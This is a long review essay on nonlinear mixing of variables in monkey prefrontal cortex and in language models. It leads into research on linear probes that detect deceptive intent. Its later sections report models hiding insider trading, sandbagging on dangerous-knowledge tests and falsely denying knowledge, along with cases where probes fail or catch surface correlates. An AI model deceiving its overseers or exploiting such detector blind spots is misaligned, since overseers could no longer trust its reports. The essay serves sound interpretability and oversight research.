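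General directions may also matter for behaviour. Before errors, generalization for the context was lower in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding of the context also fell, by 0.053 to 0.069. These drops were not significant, but their uncertainty was about three times as large, so the data hardly show that only generalization is lower before errors.

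Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Linear decoders could then read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, but decoding generalized only for the two splits the network had been trained to report. This suggests that a variable acquires a general direction when a system learns to use it.

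### Learning a combination from scratch

Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys as they learned an XOR rule, beginning with the first session. On each trial, the monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). Blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward, while the other two pairs did not, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They looked away more often on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they were learning.

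In the first of four stages of learning, linear decoders could read the colour, the shape and the XOR of the two. The neurons' sensitivities to these variables were statistically indistinguishable from a random mixture. By the last stage, decoding accuracy had fallen for colour, shape and the shape's width, which was never relevant to the task, but had not changed for the XOR. Shattering dimensionality also fell, and the share of the variance between conditions explained by a single axis rose from 47% to 58%. The sensitivities had moved towards those of a population that responds only to the XOR. Wójcik and colleagues showed mathematically that such a population solves the task with the least total firing, which offers a reason for the change, since spikes use energy.

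The XOR decoder also generalized better across conditions by the end of training. In this task, though, the XOR is the same variable as the reward, so a general direction for "this pair is rewarded" might come from an expectation of juice that reaches the prefrontal cortex from elsewhere, rather than from an abstract combination. Wójcik and colleagues found some evidence against this when they reanalysed an older set of recordings. Monkeys in that experiment reported whether two shapes matched, which is also an XOR rule, but they were rewarded for correct answers whether or not the shapes matched. Training again moved the neurons towards selectivity for the combination.

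A second experiment, with 356 neurons, tested whether the code carried over to new stimuli. Two new colours, pink and khaki, followed the same rule as the old pair. Wójcik and colleagues used "context" for what a colour implies about the shapes, so one old and one new colour shared each context. At first, neurons that distinguished the contexts in the old colours did not tend to do so in the new ones (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other pair as an ordinary decoder did. The context had been equally readable throughout, so the change was in its format. Reward expectation cannot explain this, because the analysis used the time before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know the outcome.

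The XOR of colour and shape generalized to the new colours as early as the first stage. The cortex could therefore immediately reuse the direction it had learned for this combination, although the XOR still coincided with reward. Wójcik and colleagues attribute the speed to the shapes staying the same, whereas the new colours took weeks of training to align with the old ones.

Differences in training may explain why dimensionality fell in the XOR experiment, even though monkeys in the two-object experiment did better when it was high. The monkeys in the XOR experiment learned one rule, with all its parts present from the first session. Those in the two-object experiment alternated between recognition and recall, and had to use the same memories for different responses. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a brain that must switch between conflicting tasks may keep a high-dimensional code to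 stay flexible and avoid interference. If so, the mixing in a neural population reflects its current range of tasks, and practice on a single combination can make that combination the easiest to decode.

### Recordings that limit the theory

If mixing makes flexible behaviour possible, it should increase when monkeys learn a task and decrease when they make errors. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*. They compared more than a thousand neurons recorded before training, while monkeys only watched stimuli, with more than a thousand recorded after training on a memory task. The monkeys had to judge whether two successive stimuli had the same location or, in another version, the same shape.

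Training the monkeys on locations raised the share of neurons that showed nonlinear mixing during the second stimulus from 6.2% to 12.3%. The share rose most in one part of the prefrontal cortex, from 8.2% to 21.8%. Training on shapes made no significant difference (5.8% and 6.7%), and both figures are barely above the 5% that the statistical test would flag by mistake if there were no mixing. A harder task that required remembering location and shape together produced no more mixing of shape with match status than the shape task alone. Equal-sized groups of neurons with and without nonlinear mixing carried similar amounts of information about the stimuli and about whether they matched.

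The same recordings showed no difference in mixing between correct and error trials, contrary to the 2013 result. But there were few error trials, and matching the number of trials left very little mixing even on correct ones, so a drop would have been hard to see. The measures differed too, since the 2013 team estimated the dimensionality of a whole population, while Dang and colleagues compared the strength of the interaction neuron by neuron. Many interactions too small to see clearly in any single neuron could still add up to extra dimensions.

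The group repeated the comparison with two other monkeys in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022). A monkey saw a spot, remembered its location for three seconds, and then saw a second spot in either the same location or a different one. The group counted a neuron as nonlinearly mixed if its location preference changed between the first and second spots. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 8.7% of 404 neurons met this test, compared with 4.4% of 654 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area further back that is active in many of the same tasks. The prefrontal sample also contained more classically selective neurons, but the difference remained when the group compared samples with equal shares of them.

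Mixing also increased within a single day's session as the monkeys learned where that day's non-matching spots appeared, which favours the theory. But mixing again did not differ between correct trials and errors. In the prefrontal cortex, the average test statistic for the interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors, and chance alone gives about 1. This comparison is weak evidence about whether mixing is necessary, because there was almost no detectable mixing even on correct trials.

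More telling is what Dang and colleagues found in the population as a whole. They plotted its average response to each of eight locations, once for the first spot and once for the second. Each set of eight points lay roughly on a plane. In the prefrontal cortex the two planes differed by an average angle of only 17 degrees, and in the parietal cortex by 11. Individual neurons had changed their preferences, while the population kept its information about location in nearly the same plane. (A shared plane doesn't guarantee shared directions, since the points could in principle rotate within it, but a large angle would have counted against them.)

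Mixed selectivity also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, neurons with mixed selectivity emerged in the posterior cortex of mice as the animals learned to compare two visual cues in a maze. Untrained control mice ran through the same maze and saw the same cues but never had to choose a direction based on them. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* compared many brain regions and reports a shattering dimensionality close to the maximum in all of them, although another measure of dimensionality was higher in regions that support cognition. If almost any grouping of conditions can be decoded from nearly every region, high shattering dimensionality is unlikely to distinguish flexible cortex from other regions.

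### From single neurons to the population

The percentage of mixed neurons is weak evidence about whether a variable has a general direction. For example, two neurons might respond to images in two contexts. In the first context, both fire 10 times per second for an unrewarded image and 20 times for a rewarded one. In the second, both still fire 10 times for an unrewarded image, but for a rewarded one the first neuron fires 25 times and the second 15. Each neuron has an interaction between reward and context, so 100% of the neurons are nonlinearly mixed. But the interactions cancel when the two rates are added. The sum is 20 for every unrewarded image and 40 for every rewarded one in both contexts, so it is a perfect general direction for reward.

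The reverse is possible too. If the only neuron that carries information about reward prefers rewarded images in one context and unrewarded ones in the other, reward has no general direction, even if every other neuron in the area is purely selective for something else. Whether a variable has a general direction depends on how the interactions of different neurons relate to one another, which an analysis of neurons one at a time cannot show. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about their recordings, in which neurons that responded to a single variable were rare and the general directions for context, value and action did not depend mainly on them.

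Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. A neuron that fires whenever two shapes match is purely selective for matching if the variables are the second shape and whether it matches the first. If the variables are the first shape and the second shape, it is nonlinearly mixed, because matching is an XOR of the two. In the shape task of Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, training left nonlinear mixing unchanged but raised the share of classically selective neurons from 9.0% to 22.6% in the delay after the second shape. Some of these neurons may well have signalled a match, and they would have been classified as newly mixed under another choice of variables.

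The first premise is therefore true in a modest form. Prefrontal neurons mix variables nonlinearly, much more in some tasks than in others, and the population can use that mixing to keep many combinations readable. But this does not support the further claim that such mixing deprives variables of general directions, since the same areas had both nonlinear mixing and general directions. The closest case to a variable without a general direction was context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after an image appeared. Even then, a linear decoder trained on all eight conditions read context well, and context had a general direction just before the image appeared.

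## Do language models mix concepts nonlinearly?

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks found that language models seem to compute combinations of properties they have no use for, the opposite of what Marks had set out to show. Marks took short statements about cities from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Half were plain, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and half contained "not". Marks then put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each one. Every statement therefore had three properties: who says it, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. Marks took the activations at the full stop from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

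Linear probes could read the speaker, the "not" and the truth of the statement. They could also read the XORs of these features almost perfectly, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious use in predicting text. Because a linear probe can't read an XOR from a sum of separate features, the activations must contain an interaction term. Marks then subtracted the average activation for negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for statements without "not". After that, no linear probe could detect the "not", but probes could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

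Marks scored these probes on statements that were not in their training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The probes could have fit any training labels, because each activation had 5,120 numbers and there were only about 2,400 training statements.

A deep network might produce such combinations regardless of what it has learned. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps their overall statistics. Probes could still detect the speaker and the "not", but on the XOR of the two they did no better than 75%, the score of a probe that computes OR. The interaction in the real model therefore depends on training.

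Two quick, informal checks suggest that the result may not hold for every model. In one, another researcher tested a different model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each part but reached only about 75% on the XOR, which is again what OR would give. In the other, on the very small model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

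### Why probes work anyway

If language models represented every XOR as strongly as its parts, linear probes should fail whenever the data change slightly. Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on Alice's statements. For these statements, "true" and "true XOR said by Bob" always have the same value, so the probe learns a mixture of the two. The two values are always opposite for Bob's statements, so the probe should fail on them.

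Let truth move the activation by 1 along a direction $u$, and let the XOR move it by $s$ along a perpendicular direction $w$. Going from a false statement to a true one adds $u+sw$ for Alice and $u-sw$ for Bob. A probe that uses Alice's difference as its direction then separates true from false by

$$(u+sw)\cdot(u+sw)=1+s^2 \quad\text{for Alice}, \qquad (u+sw)\cdot(u-sw)=1-s^2 \quad\text{for Bob}.$$

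At $s=1$ the probe is useless on Bob's statements. At $s=0.5$ the separation is 0.75 instead of 1.25, and at $s=0.1$ the loss is negligible. But small interactions add up. If $n$ properties differ between the training data and the new data, and truth interacts with each of them along its own direction, the separation on the new data is $1-ns^2$. With $s=0.1$, a hundred such properties would reduce the separation to zero.

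In practice, probes usually get worse gradually as the data change, and Marks's truth probe worked on Bob's statements after training only on Alice's. So most XORs must be much weaker than their parts. Marks found some direct evidence of this by ranking directions by how much the activations varied along them. The presence of "not" appeared in the first direction and the speaker in the third, but their XOR was not visible before the sixth.

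*Compressed Computation* suggests why probes tend not to use a weak XOR. In its small trained network, both a single input and the XOR of two inputs were linearly readable, but the readout for the XOR needed weights about 2.4 times as long. Probe training usually penalises the squared length of the weights, which is almost six times as large for the XOR. A probe that can fit its data with either will therefore rely mostly on the single input.

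The reason for this interaction is less clear. One proposal is interference. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, have a limited amount of attention. If one head attends to both the speaker and the negation, it will carry slightly less information about each when both are present. The direction for "Alice" then differs slightly between plain and negated statements, and a probe can use any such systematic difference. The difference would not help the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that training discourages nonlinear interactions between unrelated computations, because the computations would corrupt each other's results. If training limits interference in this way, the remaining XORs should be weak but still readable by a probe, much as Marks observed.

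Another proposal is that some combinations are useful, and early layers may compute many of them before there is enough context to determine which ones the rest of the text will require. Marks leaned towards a mixture of the two explanations, in which the model computes many useful things that happen to correlate with a given combination, and the probe adds up their weak signals. No decisive evidence supports any of these explanations.

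### Truth and negation

With negation, the model does need the combination. Paris and France are associated, so a model could judge "Paris is in France" by association alone, but association gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France". Across the city statements, truth is the XOR of "the two places belong together" and "the sentence is negated".

Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements was the opposite of the one for plain statements. The two directions were perpendicular further on and aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller, the directions from false to true were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

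In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

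Two directions help explain the change. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) defines them from the average activations on four sets of statements. Let $t_A$ be the average for true plain statements minus the average for false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements. The *general* direction is proportional to $t_A+t_N$ and keeps what the two differences have in common. The *polarity* direction is proportional to $t_A-t_N$ and reverses under negation, as association does. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had earlier looked only at layer 12 and concluded that both directions are needed to represent truth.

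So in early layers, truth comes close to being a conjunction-only representation. It is equally possible that those layers represent association and negation but do not yet represent truth. Either way, later layers turn the combination into a general direction, which an overseer who reads the wrong layer would miss.

The general direction also affects what the model does. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, using both plain and negated statements, and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The model then had to label each Spanish statement true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement like a true one, the effect was 0.85. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. An ordinary trained probe classified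 the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe can therefore be accurate even if its direction differs partly from the one the model uses.

### Truth across tasks

Language models represent truth less uniformly outside simple facts. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in some country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so those statements also had a truth direction, but a different one. Asking the model whether a statement is correct also made the probes for simple facts almost perpendicular to probes trained without the question.

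Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The cosine between two probes' directions was mostly below 0.5, and probes transferred well only between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions. Performance also dropped substantially when a probe was trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. But one probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the separate probes, and adding up the separate probes worked about equally well. These results are what we would expect if the model represented correctness as a patchwork of directions for different tasks.

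The patches may reflect something other than truth, since a model can make mistakes in arithmetic and biology for different reasons. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both general and domain-specific directions for truth itself. Probes transferred poorly between some domains, but a probe trained on all of them performed well, although a patchwork of narrow directions could also produce that result. Selectively erasing directions gave stronger evidence, isolating some that worked across all domains, some that worked in only a subset and some that worked in one. The narrow directions were more effective than the general ones at changing the model's behaviour. This is a problem for an overseer, because the direction that generalizes best may not be the one that matters most in a particular case.

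### Concepts that need more than one direction

A model might also hold a concept in a plane or a larger space, where no single direction captures all of it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional representation *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, since each could have its own direction. Points around a circle are irreducible because knowing the horizontal position narrows down the vertical one.

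Engels and colleagues searched for such representations by grouping SAE latents with similar dictionary entries. They found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. To test whether models use these circles, they posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. In early layers, they then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, about as many as guessing would.

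Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle of days is less continuous than it looks. A position between Monday and Tuesday could naturally represent the time of day, but in Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

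Neither version of the weekday circle is a conjunction-only representation, because every day has a working linear probe. Each day sits at a corner of a seven-sided figure, and a straight line can cut off any one corner. Some groups of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, have no such probe within the plane because no straight line separates them from the rest. An SAE can also represent the circle with several latents, which is how Engels and colleagues found it. They found few other clear examples and could not say whether such examples are rare or their method missed them.

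### Measuring the interaction

More recent experiments measure interaction terms directly, as neuroscientists do. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "walk", in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split the averages into parts:

$$M(\text{word},\text{class})=\mu+\alpha(\text{word})+\beta(\text{class})+\gamma(\text{word},\text{class}).$$

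Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is what the word contributes in either class, $\beta$ is what the class contributes for every word, and $\gamma$ is the interaction term. In the final layer, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among these averages, the class for 4% to 8%, and the interaction for 10% to 24%. For nouns as subjects or objects, the interaction accounted for less, 5% to 9%, which was about as much as the class.

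The interaction for nouns and verbs is therefore larger than the general difference between them. The average cosine between the noun–verb directions of two different words is roughly the class share divided by the sum of the class and interaction shares, which gives between 0.14 and 0.45. There is a general noun–verb direction, but each word's own direction differs substantially from it. When Houghton and colleagues removed the general direction, probes trained separately for each word still distinguished its noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the two largest models.

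The team also trained small networks on artificial languages to test whether an interaction develops even when the language doesn't require one. In languages where word and class contributed separately, networks with ReLU units developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks. So nonlinear units create some interaction by themselves, as the interference account predicts, but far less than Houghton and colleagues measured in the language models.

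A language model must also bind words to roles, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes each binding as the product of a word vector and a role vector, and shows how to construct linear probes for the subject, verb and object from them. Linear probes can therefore read these products, even though a product is purely an interaction. However, if the vectors for two roles are perpendicular, the directions for "dog" as subject and "dog" as object are perpendicular too, so a probe trained on "dog" only as a subject would miss it as an object.

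Interactions can also affect the output. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task in which the question appears. The interaction between fact and task accounted for about 4% of the variance early in training and 21% to 23% in post-trained models. How well a model recalls a fact therefore depends partly on the specific combination of fact and task, but this measurement doesn't show in which layers the interaction arises.

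The closest counterpart to the monkey experiments is Zeng and Wang's guessing game, in which the rules reverse without notice. They trained decoders to read the hidden rule from activations for two of the made-up words and tested them on the other two. In sessions where the model inferred the reversal, these decoders reached 0.850, compared with 0.862 for ordinary decoding, so almost all the readable information about the rule carried over to new words. A harder test varied the response and the outcome instead of the words. Averaged over all layers of the original models, ordinary decoding reached 0.750 on this test and generalization only 0.591. Further training on text from the game raised these to 0.869 and 0.666, and the share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 76%. As in the prefrontal cortex, practice made the direction for a useful variable more general, but generalization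 remained well below ordinary decoding.

### How much of the second premise survives

Language models mix concepts nonlinearly in the sense that probes can read interaction terms in their activations. These terms range from faint traces of XORs that seem useless to an interaction between word and class that is larger than the effect of class alone.

Evidence that models *use* these combinations covers fewer cases. A model that labels negated statements correctly must combine association with negation somewhere, and interventions on the circular representation of weekdays show that models can compute with a representation that needs two dimensions. For combinations such as "Alice XOR not", the only evidence is a successful probe, and interference could explain its success.

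The argument about deceptive intent depends on the strongest claim, that some concepts have no general direction at all, which has the weakest evidence. Truth nearly fits this description in a model's early layers, but it has a general direction in later layers. Correctness across unrelated tasks is a better candidate, because even a probe trained on six tasks did poorly on a seventh. But training on a broader set of tasks might still reveal a general direction. The more realistic danger for an overseer is a concept with a weak general direction and stronger local ones, because a detector could work in familiar settings but lose accuracy in new ones.

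## Deceptive intent: its parts and the search for one direction

Philosophers disagree about what lying is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there.

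The intention to deceive is the most disputed condition. A witness who fears the defendant may testify falsely without wanting to be believed, and many philosophers still call that a lie.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) follows the philosopher James Mahon in defining deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Deception therefore requires success, but the means can be a lie, a misleading truth or silence. Deceptive intent is the aim to deceive by any of these means, whether or not it succeeds.

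### A definition for AI systems

It is hard to say what a piece of software believes or intends. Sahbane and colleagues use a formal definition, which Ward developed with other coauthors, that refers only to behaviour. It applies to games in which each agent's decisions, observations and payoffs are known:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
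- An agent *intends* an outcome if it would be content to switch to some alternative policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.
- One agent *deceives* another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

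In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. If the opponent were never going to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points by retreating, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which means that it intends to prevent it. The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the weak signaller is strong.

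The signaller meets the last condition because it defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The formal definition therefore covers agents that have no belief either way, while deceptive intent in the ordinary sense requires believing that something is false. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, an agent can satisfy it without any internal variable for deception.

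### Hard cases

Three parts recur in these definitions: a belief that something is false, an assertion, and an aim to mislead. Each can occur without the others.

Someone who makes an honest error asserts a falsehood and wants others to believe it, but thinks it is true. They have no deceptive intent, so a deception detector that flags every false sentence would wrongly flag theirs. A novelist also has no deceptive intent, because they write sentences they know are false without intending readers to believe them.

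A misleading truth is meant to deceive but contains no false sentence. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him last night. Mary believes her answer but not the conclusion she wants John to draw, that she hasn't seen Valentino. A probe that detects whether a model believes its own sentence would therefore not flag an answer like hers. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* also counts withholding information as deception if it leads someone to a false conclusion, and the agent must want that conclusion for the deception to be deliberate. This kind of deception is even harder for a probe to detect, because there is no sentence at whose tokens an overseer could read the activations.

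A falsehood can also come from habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a model that developers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model probably has no view about what Alice should believe. They compare it to a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. The owner wrongly thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may be repeating what worked. In principle, the formal test of intention can distinguish habit from intent by telling the model that Alice already holds the false belief. A model that answered wrongly in order to give her that belief would stop, while one acting from habit would continue.

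Deceptive intent in language models may be hardest to judge in role-play. Smith and colleagues took a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, in which the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would score this as dishonest. But if the model believes it is writing a scene for a user who knows it is fiction, only the character has deceptive intent.

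### Several parts, one direction?

A model can represent a concept with a single vector even if the concept's definition has several parts, and training on text prediction could favor such a vector for deception. A character who is lying will dodge follow-up questions and tell a friend something different in private, and neither the falsehood nor the wish to be believed is enough to predict this behavior alone. Bernardi and colleagues' small digit network acquired general directions for only the two variables it had to report, and a model whose predictions often depend on who is deceiving whom might similarly acquire one for deception.

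But a model might also represent the parts of deceptive intent without ever combining them. Suppose it chooses whichever reply it expects the user to rate highest. It represents that a company recalled a painkiller because of contamination, predicts that customers would rather hear about a packaging defect, and gives that as the reason. This could meet the behavioural definition of deception, although no step requires the model to represent "I am deceiving this customer". Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that searches ahead. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's line of fire, without any component that represents them.

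A linear detector can still work when deceptive intent has separate parts. If each part has a direction with steady readings, an overseer can add the readings, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular directions. But that example concerned a single statement, and adding can fail when there are several. A doctor who says "Many people think antibiotics cure colds, but they don't" believes one claim is false and wants the patient to believe another. A detector that adds "something here is false" to "the speaker wants to be believed" would flag the doctor. To avoid this, it must identify which claim the speaker wants believed. Reading activations only at the tokens of one claim may solve this if the model represents the claims separately at their own tokens. Deceptive intent requires the belief and the aim to concern the same claim, and this relation supports the third premise better than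 the number of parts does.

### Probes that worked

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two training sets. One contained responses to simple role-play scenarios. The other used prompts that told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual sentence as its response in both cases. The training left out the last five tokens, so the probe might get the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false, and it had to pick up the effect of the instruction.

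The team then tested the probes on situations in which the model hid insider trading, deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, or played a dishonest salesman. The AUROCs were those already mentioned, from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. But that false-alarm rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the probe sometimes reacts to deception as a topic. The rate could be much higher on honest answers in situations that tempt the model to deceive.

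Instructed lies might also differ from those a model tells without being asked. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a fact, a question about it, and either an instruction to be honest or deceptive or only an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on the uninstructed cases reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed cases reached at most 0.918 on the uninstructed ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed cases. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The two directions therefore share a substantial component, but each also has a large part of its own.

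Luikham also added a direction from one setting to activations in the other. Adding the instructed direction to uninstructed prompts raised the average fabrication score, as judged by another model, from 6 to 85 out of 100. This is good evidence that a direction from one context can cause deception in another. However, the directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, where the two settings' directions were almost perpendicular and a probe could barely detect uninstructed deception. These directions may act like an instruction to deceive, which would explain why they change behaviour without revealing deception that the model chose by itself.

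*Rift* (2026) reports even broader transfer. A probe trained on English lies perfectly ranked lies above honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and probes transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. But the model had been told to lie in both formats, and controls for answer length gave mixed results across model families.

### Why a probe might fail to generalize

Many other tests have failed, and a failure can have any of three causes. The model may have no direction common to the two kinds of lie. It may have one, but the probe learned a *correlate*, something that accompanied lying only in the training data. Or the labels may be wrong, and some of the "lies" involve no deception.

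These explanations lead to different predictions. If the probe has learned a correlate, varied training data should help, and the probe should score below chance where the correlate reverses. If the problem is the labels, careful relabelling should help. The absence of a common direction becomes the likely explanation only if a probe keeps failing with varied training data and sound labels.

### Liars' Bench

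In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. Its seven datasets include games in which the model must convince the user of something false about itself, concealed insider trading, wrong answers to hazardous questions, and false denials of knowledge. An answer counts as a lie if the model asserts what it believes to be false, whether or not it aims to mislead. Its belief is defined as whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

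*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's results and retests them. On most of the datasets, probes trained on contrasting instructions were close to chance at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The most striking failure occurred when models denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question they had been shown to know. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.12, so the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

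These lies may still share a direction with other lies. The failing probe used activations from layer 20. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the middle layer, it reached an AUROC of 0.936, although it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. But that probe may have detected denials of knowledge rather than deception. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Classifying answers only by whether they deny knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

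To control for wording, the team kept only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The middle-layer probe still scored 0.779, while only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so wording does not fully explain the probe's score. However, the lies and honest answers were responses to different questions, so the score may partly reflect differences in topic.

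The same team built a direction for one part of these lies, whether the model knows the answer. They put the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. The difference between the two sets' average activations separated lies from identically worded honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, another open model. It did only slightly better than random directions in Qwen and no better in Gemma, though the Gemma test had just 34 lies. At least some models therefore seem to have a usable direction for the knowledge that a false denial conceals.

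This dataset's labels are also a problem. Safety training teaches models to refuse hazardous questions, and they may say "I don't know" as a habitual form of refusal. Such a denial is false, but the model may not be trying to make anyone believe it.

### Transfer across kinds of lie

Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset at a time. In Llama, these probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850, or 0.915 without the denials of knowledge. A patchwork of unrelated directions should score at chance on this leave-one-out test, so the result favours a direction that is at least partly general.

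It is less certain what that direction represents. The team made another detector by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference in average activations. This detector used no lies from the benchmark, but it averaged 0.899 across Llama's five datasets and 0.900 across Gemma's. It averaged only 0.762 for Mistral and 0.441 for Qwen. However, a direction made from sycophantic and plain-spoken characters, none of whom was a deceiver, transferred slightly better in Llama when the denials were excluded (0.936 against 0.917). Both directions may reflect a manner of speaking that often accompanies lies.

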